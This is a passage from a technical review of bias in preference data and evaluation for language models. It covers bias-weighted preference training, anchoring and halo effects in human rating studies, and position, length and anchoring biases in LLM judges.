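The bias changes fewer labels than the random swaps do (12% compared with 20%), but it reverses the majority. A reward model can therefore withstand a lot of random error and still be vulnerable to a modest bias.

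Methods that correct for random error don't solve this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. If ε is the share of labels swapped at random, the corrected loss is:

((1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, the formula turns the 56% in the table into (0.56 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 60%, which is correct. It turns the biased 48% into about 47%, which makes the error slightly worse. The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

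### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues propose a correction aimed at bias. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each choice, and training then uses a lower β for the suspect ones:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is the estimated probability that the choice was biased. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals 0.5, and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes θ. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice that looks sound (D = 0.1) has β = logistic(4) = 0.982, and a suspect one (D = 0.9) has β = logistic(−4) = 0.018. When the two answers have equal scores, training on the sound-looking choice moves the scores about 55 times as strongly as training on the suspect one.

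This can overturn a majority. Suppose one rater chooses the right answer, with D = 0.1, and three choose a tempting wrong one, with D = 0.9. Ordinary training scores the wrong answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. With the new values of β, the loss is lowest when the right answer scores about 3.6 points higher.

D describes a rater's choice, so a tricky question does not by itself make an answer suspect. Horter and colleagues use a problem from Tversky and Kahneman in which people read that Linda is outspoken and concerned about discrimination, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or one who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A rater who picks the first has resisted the bias, and that choice keeps nearly its full weight.

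On BRU, a set of 205 questions about eight biases, models trained with weights based on the choice answered correctly 54.6% of the time. Models trained with weights based only on the question answered correctly 9.4% of the time, about the same as with ordinary training.

### Results with simulated raters

The main experiment used CogBias, a collection of about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues kept only the least and most biased options in each case and treated the least biased as correct. They then created labels in fixed proportions, usually three for the biased option to one for the correct option. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the language model Mistral-7B.

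Without this training, Mistral-7B chose the correct option 42.4% of the time. The table shows how often it did so afterwards.

| Biased labels per correct label | Ordinary training (β = 1) | Training with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varied at random between questions | 49.3% | 83.7% |

Ordinary training amplified the bias in the labels. A quarter of the labels were correct, but the model trained on them chose the correct option only 1.8% of the time. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did not help, which makes sense because a constant β mostly rescales the rewards.

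The correction also worked on a second model, Qwen3-8B, which improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. The correction did not significantly change Mistral-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On BRU, the corrected model did much better than the model with ordinary training, but its 8.3-point lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant because the test had only 21 questions.

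The preferences in these experiments did not come from people. Real raters' biases would vary with the question, the screen and their mood, so they would not choose the biased option at a fixed rate. Every item also had one option that counted as correct and another that displayed a known bias, but answers to a booking request seldom fit those two categories. A rater may choose a longer reply because it looks thorough, because it mentions that the lift is broken, or both, and giving that choice less weight would discard useful information along with the bias.

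The method depends heavily on the accuracy of the model that estimates D. This detector identified the more biased option in 82.2% of validation pairs, but its accuracy varied by type of bias. For the 21 types on which it was more than 85% accurate, the correction raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four types on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point.

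The researchers also used correct answers to adjust the detector. With 20 labelled examples of each bias, they identified the bias types where it was consistently wrong and reversed its verdicts on those. They chose k and θ by checking which values best separated correct choices from biased ones. A company can prepare such examples for the Linda problem, which has a known correct answer, but it would struggle to do so for the best way to greet a caller.

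The settings also make it unclear what the human labels contributed. The CogBias run used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, so β drops from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5. This nearly deletes every choice that the detector flags as biased. In the 3:1 experiment, each training question had labels for both options, so the remaining labels mostly repeated the detector's choices. Training directly on those choices might have worked just as well. The researchers compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but these comparisons don't test that possibility.

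The researchers simulated a less accurate detector by adding random error to its scores. The weights still did more good than harm at 57% accuracy, but this was a calculation about the weights, and the researchers did not retrain a model with the noisier scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a broader objection. They doubt that one model of error with extra parameters can handle every kind of inconsistent answer. A low β may suit a rater who had no opinion, because giving that answer less weight discards little information. A rater who misread the question needs a clearer question, because giving the answer less weight won't reveal what that person thinks.

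### Whether to override what people say they prefer

Horter and colleagues raise the objection that their own method is paternalistic, because it uses a language model to judge that raters did not really prefer the answers they chose. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts save people effort but have no such benefit for a chatbot, and that users may accept a chatbot's biased answers with little questioning.

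This reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where simple logic shows that the popular answer is wrong, but it is weaker elsewhere. Experiments show that a bias affects people on average, but they cannot show that it caused a particular rater's choice. Someone who prefers a warm response may be susceptible to flattery or may just like warmth. The detector can only estimate which is true, and its estimate could reflect the taste of whoever trained it.

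The case for overriding a choice also depends on why the company asked. Coyne recommends different roles for different kinds of question: extending the developers' judgement, providing evidence or exercising authority. The last column of the table applies these roles to correcting bias.

| Question | Recommended role | When a developer can justifiably discount a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension | When it departs from what the developer wants |
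| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | When better evidence contradicts it |
| Is it offensive to repeat words from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views | When it misreports what the rater thinks |
| Should the chatbot say who won a contested election, or decline to answer? | Authority | When the procedure was faulty |

Coyne argues that under the extension model, developers have no reason to defer to raters they think are wrong. InstructGPT is an example of the extension model, because its developers said they were aligning it with their own preferences. Lowering β is then no more paternalistic than correcting an employee's work. The developers may still be imposing their tastes on the public, and Coyne accepts that the extension model risks elitism and paternalism towards users.

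The case for correcting a rating is strongest when factual evidence shows it was wrong. If a rater prefers a confident answer that gives the wrong dose, a medical reference can show the mistake. A language model's suspicion that the rater was biased is much weaker grounds, because a biased rater can still be right. When a company uses raters to learn what a community finds offensive, their views are what it wants to measure. It shouldn't dismiss a view for seeming irrational, though it can correct for the effects of a misleading rating screen.

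Developers have the least room to correct raters' judgements when the raters have authority. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature, whose decisions count because its members represent the public. Developers can still shuffle the order of answers, because this treats every opinion alike. Giving less weight to votes that a language model labels as biased is closer to throwing out ballots. On this view, the company would at least need the raters' consent to such a rule before they vote.

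Coyne also warns companies against claiming to follow raters' judgement while keeping control themselves, since this can appear to shift responsibility away from the company. A company that discounts a third of its raters' choices should disclose this rather than describe the result simply as human preferences.

Coyne's main recommendation is to collect different kinds of judgement separately. A company building a booking assistant could ask raters whether a reply gives the right time, and separately ask which reply sounds nicer. It could then check the answers about the time against the booking record and leave the preferences as they are.

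Where there is no record to check, the company could return some of the discounted comparisons to the raters, explain the suspected bias and ask whether they want to change their answers. The explanation alone might sway them, so some raters should get the same explanation for choices that the detector did not flag. If raters change both kinds of choice equally often, the detector has probably not found a bias.

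## Reference scores, scales and question order in rating studies

After training a booking assistant, a company usually asks people to score the assistant's answers. The study's designers choose which numbers the raters may use, whether they see an example of a good answer, how many questions go on each screen and which system comes first. Any of these choices can change the scores even though the assistant stays the same.

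### Three rating formats

A fixed scale, often called a Likert scale, offers a few set options, such as 1 to 5. It is quick to use, but raters have to decide for themselves what a 4 means. Some avoid the ends of the scale and others use them freely, so two people with the same opinion may give different scores. Elangovan and colleagues cite research in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again soon afterwards, and note that people rate very good or very bad items more consistently than those in the middle.

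Magnitude estimation uses a free numerical scale. The rater usually sees a reference answer with a preset score, such as 100, and gives 200 to an answer that seems twice as good or 50 to one that seems half as good. This allows finer distinctions, but the reference score can anchor the rater's judgments. Without a reference, each rater has to choose their own range of numbers.

In a side-by-side comparison, people judge only which of two answers or systems is better. In *HAL* (2026), people exchanged at least two turns with each of two chatbots and then said which seemed more human, choosing from "Certainly A", "Likely A", "Tie", "Likely B" and "Certainly B". As in RLHF, position can sway the choice, and the preferred answer or system may still be poor.

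The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly with the number of answers. Six answers make 15 possible pairs, so *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* arranged the six answers to each prompt in a circle and paired each one only with its two neighbours, which left six pairs. Raters did not know which models had written the answers, and each rater saw them in a different order.

### Showing or withholding a reference answer

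Researchers had already found that people rate more consistently when they use magnitude estimation. Santhanam and colleagues suspected that the reference score might be anchoring raters, and tested this in a 2020 experiment with 77 crowdworkers.

Three chatbots each replied to 50 conversations from Reddit. Every worker scored all 150 replies on a free scale for readability (whether the reply was fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (whether it was relevant to the conversation). Each worker gave 300 scores in total.

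The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four versions of the task. Two versions showed the reply a person had written on Reddit, with a score of 100 for both qualities. The other two showed neither the reply nor the score. In each pair, one version put both questions on the same screen and the other put them on successive screens.

The table gives the average score and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how consistently raters score the same items. An ICC of 1 means perfect consistency.

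| Questions | Reference | Raters | Average score | ICC, readability | ICC, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | Withheld | 18 | 58.9 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| Both on one screen | Shown | 22 | 72.9 | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| One per screen | Withheld | 18 | 61.3 | 0.874 | 0.151 |
| One per screen | Shown | 19 | 69.0 | 0.835 | 0.727 |

Showing raters the reference raised the average by 14.0 points with both questions on one screen and by 7.8 points with one per screen. Readability rose more than coherence. With both questions on one screen, readability went from 65.0 to 83.1 and coherence from 52.9 to 62.7. Raters who saw the reference were more consistent in three of the four comparisons, with the largest improvement for coherence with one question per screen. They were slightly less consistent for readability with one question per screen.

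These ICCs must describe the average score of a whole group, because one subgroup of seven people had an ICC of −0.88, and the figure for a single rater in a group of seven cannot fall below about −0.17. A standard formula converts the ICC for an average of k raters into the figure for one:

single-rater ICC = ICC / (k − (k − 1) × ICC)

For readability with both questions on one screen, this gives about 0.14 without the reference and 0.35 with it. The reference made individual raters more consistent, but one person's score still predicted other people's scores only weakly.

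### What moved the average

Santhanam and colleagues interpret the higher scores as anchoring. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the number or the text caused the shift, since workers always saw the two together.

Another difficulty is that the reference sets the unit of measurement. If the human reply is worth 100, someone who thinks another reply is seven-tenths as good will give it 70. Without a reference, the same person might give it 7, 35 or 70. If some people would otherwise have used small numbers, giving everyone the same unit raises the average score without changing anyone's opinion.

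The researchers also compared workers who took less than the average time with those who took more. Two tables in the paper give conflicting sizes for these subgroups, so the table below uses the set that reproduces the overall averages.

| Questions | Raters | Average, reference withheld | Average, reference shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | Faster | 71.2 (11 people) | 73.5 (11 people) |
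| Both on one screen | Slower | 39.7 (7 people) | 72.4 (11 people) |
| One per screen | Faster | 62.0 (14 people) | 64.0 (14 people) |
| One per screen | Slower | 58.8 (4 people) | 83.0 (5 people) |

The faster raters' average moved by only about two points, so nearly all of the shift comes from a few slower ones. The seven who averaged 39.7 may simply have chosen a lower range of numbers, or perhaps people who work slowly study the reference more closely and are more influenced by it. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because reading the reference takes time and may have moved some people into the slower group.

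With so few people, chance could also explain part of the shift. If raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 14-point difference would be about 2.2 standard errors and the 7.8-point difference about 1.2. The paper reports p < 0.001 for both, which is hard to get from groups of this size unless the analysis treated each person's many scores as independent.

The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that showing people a scored reference changes the scores they give, but weaker evidence that it distorts their judgement.

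### Agreement without accuracy

The higher ICCs are open to a similar doubt. The number 100 may have raised them by giving raters a common unit. A pull towards 100 doesn't explain them by itself, because if every score moves halfway to 100, the differences between raters and the differences between replies both halve, and the ICC stays the same.

The reference text is a more interesting possible source of bias because it changes with every conversation. Suppose someone asks where to eat, and the reference reply is "Try the Thai place on Mill Road." One chatbot writes "The Thai place is a place" and another asks "Do you want something cheap?" The second reply is more useful, but the first looks more like the reference. Raters who score replies by their resemblance to the reference will agree with one another more, but they will make the same mistakes.

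A calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that without a reference, differences in quality between replies add a variance of 100 to the scores and disagreement between raters adds 300. The single-rater ICC is 100 / 400 = 0.25. Now suppose the reference leads all raters to reward resemblance to it as well, which adds a variance of 200 unrelated to quality. The ICC doubles to 300 / 600 = 0.5, but even the average of a huge number of raters now has a correlation of only about 0.58 with quality, compared with almost 1 without the reference.

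The reference may also have improved the ratings. "Relevant to the topic and context" is a vague standard, and an example of a relevant reply could have helped workers understand it. That would be a legitimate reason for the ICC for coherence to rise from 0.151 to 0.727, but we can't tell from the ICC which explanation is right.

To separate them, researchers could use a fixed scale from 0 to 100 with clear descriptions at both ends, so that raters don't need a reference to supply the unit. They would randomly assign raters to see no reference, only the text, only a number, or both. Raters could watch a computer draw the number at random, as with Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. The number would then contain no information about the replies, so any shift in ratings towards it would be bias.

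The rated replies should include some with known faults, such as scrambled sentences or answers taken from another conversation. If the reference text improves measurement, raters who see it should distinguish the faulty replies from the sound ones more clearly than raters who don't. If they only agree with each other more, it is more likely that the reference text has anchored their ratings.

Researchers could also give two groups different human replies as references for the same chatbot answers. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) swapped the reference answers for a benchmark score in several languages. One system's unchanged output scored 91.62 against one set and 86.67 against another. In Swedish the swap made almost no difference, which the paper attributes to both sets favouring the same system. For chatbot ratings, the two references should therefore differ in style, because a swap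 can't reveal a preference they share.

Machine translation researchers disagree about whether reference texts bias raters. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, concluded that a reference translation strongly biases people who judge other translations against it. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, identified possible errors in the earlier analyses and found no significant evidence of such bias. Even if the later finding is right, it may not apply to chatbots, because two good replies to "Where should I eat?" may have nothing in common, while two correct translations of a sentence should mean the same thing.

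Excluding people who disagree can also produce high agreement. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* began with six raters and left one out because that person agreed less with the others (0.49) than they did among themselves (0.56). That rater may have been careless or may have noticed something the other five missed.

A better check compares the ratings with an external outcome, such as whether a booking assistant's callers got the table they wanted. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) compared quality scores for conversations on a matchmaking platform with whether the customers converted. In a first sample of 14, successful conversations seemed to score lower, but a second phase reversed this. Some of the qualities in the overall score had no association with conversion and diluted the useful ones. The scores came mainly from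 language models, but the same check works for human ratings.

### Earlier experiments on consistency

A finding in *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) prompted the 2020 experiment. The study used 100 outputs from each of three programs that turn structured data into sentences, and three crowdworkers rated each output for naturalness, informativeness and overall quality. Some workers used a six-point scale, some used magnitude estimation, and some used a version of it in which they also ranked the programs' outputs against one another.

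In each cell of the table, the first figure is the ICC when workers answered all three questions in one task, and the second is the ICC when each question was a separate task.

| Quality rated | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | With ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.07 → 0.12 | −0.03 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.42 |
| Informativeness | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.59 → 0.79 | 0.72 → 0.82 |
| Overall quality | 0.02 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.68 |

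When workers answered the questions separately, magnitude estimation with ranking was the most consistent format for every quality. But separating the questions often affected consistency as much as changing the scale did, and when workers answered them together, the six-point scale was by far the most consistent for informativeness. The experiment can't show whether the free scale or the reference caused the improvement, because both kinds of magnitude estimation used a reference with a preset number.

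Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested four formats for judging chatbot replies, with 40 workers per format. Magnitude estimation with the reference fixed at 100 produced intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.95 for readability and 0.92 for coherence. The ICCs fell to 0.83 and 0.81 when a formula set a different reference value for each conversation. A six-point scale produced 0.75 and 0.83, so its consistency for coherence was about the same as with the changing reference. Ranking the replies from best to worst did no better overall than the six-point scale. The fixed reference therefore seems to have helped, perhaps because workers didn't have to adjust to a new unit each time.

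The 2020 experiment added a free scale without a reference, which that study lacked. Santhanam's 2021 dissertation, *Towards Adapting Cognitive Architectures for Knowledgeable & Personalized Dialogue Systems*, covers both studies but does not include the follow-up that was meant to separate the effect of the number from that of the text. Nobody else seems to have repeated the experiment on chatbots.

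### Halo effects between questions

The 2019 study also suggests that a reference can lead raters to score two different qualities more alike. Readability and coherence scores correlated at 0.1 on the six-point scale, but at 0.79 when the reference was set at 100 and 0.77 when its value changed. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring. Resemblance to the reference or workers' habits with numbers could also have influenced both scores, since someone who uses small numbers for readability will probably use them for coherence too.

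Ratings of different qualities can be strongly correlated even without a reference score. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked 124 crowdworkers to read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and to rate 18 qualities, including accuracy, trust and rapport, from 1 to 5. Many of the ratings were correlated, and those for satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy were the most closely correlated with each other. Ratings of humanness, rapport and novelty were more independent.

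Müller and colleagues call this a pronounced halo effect, which is plausible, especially since the workers were guessing at the feelings of someone they had never met. But someone who gets accurate recommendations has good reason to be satisfied and to trust the recommender, so the ratings would correlate somewhat even if every one were perfect. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.793 between response quality and task completion in 776 conversations with audio models, and explains it the same way.

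Researchers can test for a halo effect by changing only one quality. For example, they could replace a correct film title in a transcript with a wrong one and see whether ratings of rapport also fall. Hosking and colleagues' experiment, in which raters also marked irrelevant answers as less factual, comes closer to this test than correlational evidence does.

Müller and colleagues also report that a single worker's ratings had a reliability of 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction and only 0.12 for humanness. Averaging the ratings of about five workers raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.41. Reliability for humanness may have been low partly because both speakers in every conversation were human, so there was little difference for raters to agree on.

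The paper also reports a simpler ICC, which was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. These zeros probably come from a problem in fitting the simpler model. The paper attributes them to some workers being stricter than others, but the formula behind the 0.30 also counts differences in strictness as error, so the two measures should be about equal.

The paper recommends asking fewer questions, since many answers are redundant. This saves raters' time and may reduce fatigue, but it doesn't remove a halo effect, because if a pleasant tone raises every score, it will also raise the remaining scores.

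### Order and carry-over

When people try two systems, their experience of the first can affect how they rate the second, an effect called carry-over. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), a small robot study, may show this effect. Participants saw a cute robot and a plain one, in an order that varied between people. On average, they gave the robot they saw first an overall rating of 3.86 and the other 3.35. The researchers suggest that people used the first robot they saw as a baseline.

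Giving half the participants each order cancels a simple advantage for whichever robot comes first, but not every kind of carry-over, as the cuteness ratings show.

| Robot | Cuteness when seen first | Cuteness when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Cute | 3.71 | 4.29 |
| Plain | 3.14 | 2.43 |

The gap between the robots is 0.57 in ratings of the first robot people saw, but 1.86 in ratings of the second. Averaging over both orders gives a gap of about 1.2, twice the gap in first ratings. Both figures may be useful, since some customers compare products, but a developer who wants to know how an assistant will seem to someone who has used no other should look at the first ratings separately. The averages in this study appear to come from only seven people in each order, so these differences could all be due to chance.

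*ParallelPilot* (2026) looked for order effects in 16 people's ratings of tools for programming with AI and found no significant difference between first and second sessions on any of five measures. With 16 people, however, a difference has to reach about half a standard deviation to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, as the paper acknowledges.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) has a better design for detecting carry-over. In the study, 354 people checked an image classifier's work in two sessions. The classifier was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session, depending on the group. The second session was identical for everyone, so any systematic difference between the groups in it must come from the first. Chatbot researchers could copy this by giving people a poor, average or excellent assistant and then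 having everyone rate the same one. There seems to be little recent evidence from experiments of this size on how order affects chatbot ratings, apart from Arena's finding that voters favour the answer on the left.

### Separate questions and preregistration

Asking one question at a time is a sensible precaution against halo effects, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the experiment by Novikova and colleagues, separate tasks reduced the correlation between naturalness and overall quality from 0.54 to about zero on the six-point scale, but the correlation between informativeness and quality rose from zero to 0.54. The experiment also changed more than the number of questions, because workers who rated naturalness separately no longer saw the data that the sentence was based on.

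In the 2020 experiment, the reference raised scores less when the questions were on separate screens, but in that layout raters without a reference agreed very little about coherence. The same people still rated both readability and coherence, always in that order. Using different people for each question would prevent one answer from influencing the next, but would require more raters. If the same people have to answer both, the researcher should at least vary the order.

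Preregistration helps address researchers' own biases. Researchers publish their hypothesis, number of participants and planned analysis before collecting data. Without this plan, a researcher who can divide raters by speed, experience, question and layout has many chances to find a striking difference and may forget how many comparisons showed no difference. Santhanam and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and say they plan to preregister future ones. Preregistration does not replace the other precautions, because a preregistered study can still have a misleading rating screen.

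### Checklists

Elangovan and colleagues combine many of these precautions in their ConSiDERS framework, which has six parts. They advise researchers to check that results are consistent, choose scoring criteria that suit the task, and use test questions that reveal differences between models. They also advise considering users' experience and biases, including safety and privacy, and making the evaluation practical to run on a large scale. For a system that drafts emails, researchers using the framework would eventually measure how much time people save as well as how much they like the drafts. Their position paper collects advice from other fields and does not report an experiment comparing evaluations with and without the framework.

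In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) adapted a 12-question list that Kahneman and two colleagues wrote for business decisions, focusing on biases in crowdworkers. One question is whether workers might focus too much on a particular reference point. In the paper's example, people who have seen several products unrelated to cooking may accept an ordinary saucepan as a "paella pan". Other questions concern the halo effect, workers' existing beliefs, and whether they know how long the task will take. Researchers should preferably go through the list before collecting data, when they can still change the task, but they can also use it to describe the limitations of existing data.

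Draws and colleagues applied the list to 27 crowdsourcing studies from 2018 to 2020. They judged that anchoring could have affected 22 of the studies and a halo effect could have affected 21, but only eight studies discussed any of the possible biases. The counts include every risk that a study's description did not rule out, so they don't measure how often bias occurred.

A case study in the same paper comes closest to testing the checklist. In a pilot, 109 workers labelled the viewpoints of web search results about zoos and social networks. Prompted by the checklist to consider anchoring, the researchers compared each worker's first label with the average of that worker's later ones and found a correlation of 0.31. They then revised the task and collected new labels from 56 workers. The correlation fell to 0.04, and agreement between workers rose from 0.21 to 0.79.

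Several changes could have contributed to the fall from 0.31 to 0.04. The researchers removed ambiguous search results, required workers with better records, recruited from more countries and used nine topics instead of two. Removing ambiguous items would raise agreement even if the workers were just as biased as before. There was also no control group, and the fall is not itself statistically significant by a standard calculation, because the second group was small. The checklist can explain only part of any improvement, because the idea of removing ambiguous results came from further analysis of the pilot data.

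Nobody seems to have tested directly whether either checklist reduces bias. A suitable experiment would give the checklist to a random half of the participating research teams and ask every team to design a rating study for the same chatbots. Crowdworkers would complete all the studies. The organisers could include identical answers under different labels and answers with known faults, and check which designs led raters to score the identical answers differently or miss the faults. The number of teams would matter more than the number of raters, because the checklist is supposed to change the designs.

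Until someone runs such an experiment, developers have better reason to trust particular precautions than to trust a completed checklist. Shuffling the order of answers evens out the advantage of a position across systems, on average, when that advantage is the same for every system. Developers can easily check the effect of a reference score in a pilot by withholding it from half the raters. *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) likewise directly measured the size of several common biases in judgements of search results.

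## Whether language models used as judges remove human bias

Human raters get tired and have to be paid, so developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that rates answers instead. A company might show it a caller's message and two replies from a booking assistant, and ask which reply is better. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared five judge models. The setup that agreed best with human raters cost about $0.001 per comparison, or about $10 for 10,000 comparisons.

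### How human bias can persist

An LLM judge can pick up human biases in training because it learns from text people wrote and often from preferences they expressed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to find out which stage of training matters most. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction datasets and, separately, on each other's. Then they measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked what percentage to allocate to some purpose, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74%.

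Models with the same original training had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Cleaning up the human-written examples in the instruction data would therefore probably leave much of the pattern in place. But OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the original training text may not be the only cause. The models also did not simply copy people, since OLMo's score for the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes, was slightly negative after instruction training, the opposite of the human bias.

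Validation can also preserve human bias. Developers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, so if people overrate confident answers, a judge that does the same scores well. Catching errors that the raters missed lowers a judge's score. Ghafouri and colleagues warn in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that high agreement means nothing where the raters had no real opinion. High agreement can also hide differences between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that three favoured longer answers and one did not.

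Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that experts had compared. The judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but scored only 0.38 to 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for the gap, can't fully account for it. If chance agreement is one third, as the paper assumes, 85% corresponds to a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The percentages leave out comparisons that the experts called a tie, and the kappas probably include them, so much of the gap may come from answers that the experts found equally good.

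A language model judge can also exaggerate a human preference. Soumik showed model judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the formatting that produces headings and lists. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people is a very small sample, but a gap this wide should still worry a developer comparing chatbots that format their answers differently.

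### Position and length

Showing a judge the same two answers in both orders reveals whether position affects its verdicts. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer 50% of the time. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from 50% by only 0.2 percentage points, while Qwen 3 8B deviated by 19.2. Yet Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 when it judged the same items again, so a developer who only reran it would have seen consistent verdicts and missed the bias.

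A model can show little position bias on one task and much more on another. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points from even on MT-Bench, but showed one of the clearest position biases in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models had to choose between a research design and a version with a planted flaw. It often chose correctly in only one of the two orders, even though its explanations in those cases identified the flaw 92% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from even on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested it on summaries, 908 of its verdicts were inconsistent between orders, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second.

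The layout of the prompt can also affect a language model's verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts. The models tended to favour whichever summary was next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs when the article came before the summaries, and for 7% when it came after them.

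Studies conflict on whether answer length affects the verdicts of language model judges. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict and found almost no correlation for any judge. Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. Soumik's score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

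| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for padding (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The padded pairs are the better test, because their extra length adds nothing useful. The near-zero correlations are suspiciously low, since even a good judge should favour longer answers somewhat. Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 for summaries. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When they had the models limit every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%.

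### Earlier scores as anchors

Many companies have a judge score an answer, send it back for revision if the score is too low, and then score the new version. If the old score stays in the prompt, it can anchor the new one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models and 20 texts of moderate to good quality, including summaries, code reviews and stories. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and 4 or more counted as acceptance.

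The researchers ran each judge under three conditions: the prompt contained no history, stated that the text was a revision, or also included an attempt number and an earlier score. They drew the earlier score at random from scores below 4, so it contained no information about the text, but they didn't tell the judge that. The table compares the full history with no history. Cohen's d is the change in score divided by the typical spread of the scores.

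| Judge | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

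The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. It isn't clear that the earlier score itself caused the drop, because the full history also added the attempt number. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one story, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the new score about as much as an earlier score of 3.9. This differs from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment, where a higher number led to higher estimates. GPT-4.1 may have treated any failing score as a sign of a problem with the story. Whatever the cause, a company using such a judge would reject good revisions because of their history.

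Old labels had a similar effect on real data. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 222 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An earlier classifier had labelled all of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the items when it wasn't given the wrong label and 11.3% when it was. This resembles what happened when people saw GPT-4's suggested labels, except that in this study people had already established the right answers.

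The researchers tried two changes to the prompt: asking the model to analyse the text step by step first, and warning it to ignore the history. Neither reduced the drop in GPT-4.1's score on one summarisation task, which was 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step analysis and 0.46 with the warning. The warning did better on 219 other campaign items, to which the researchers had attached wrong labels. These labels lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% with the ordinary prompt, but with the warning it was 74.4% with or without them. A developer could test a warning on their own task, but deleting the old score is simpler and certain to work.

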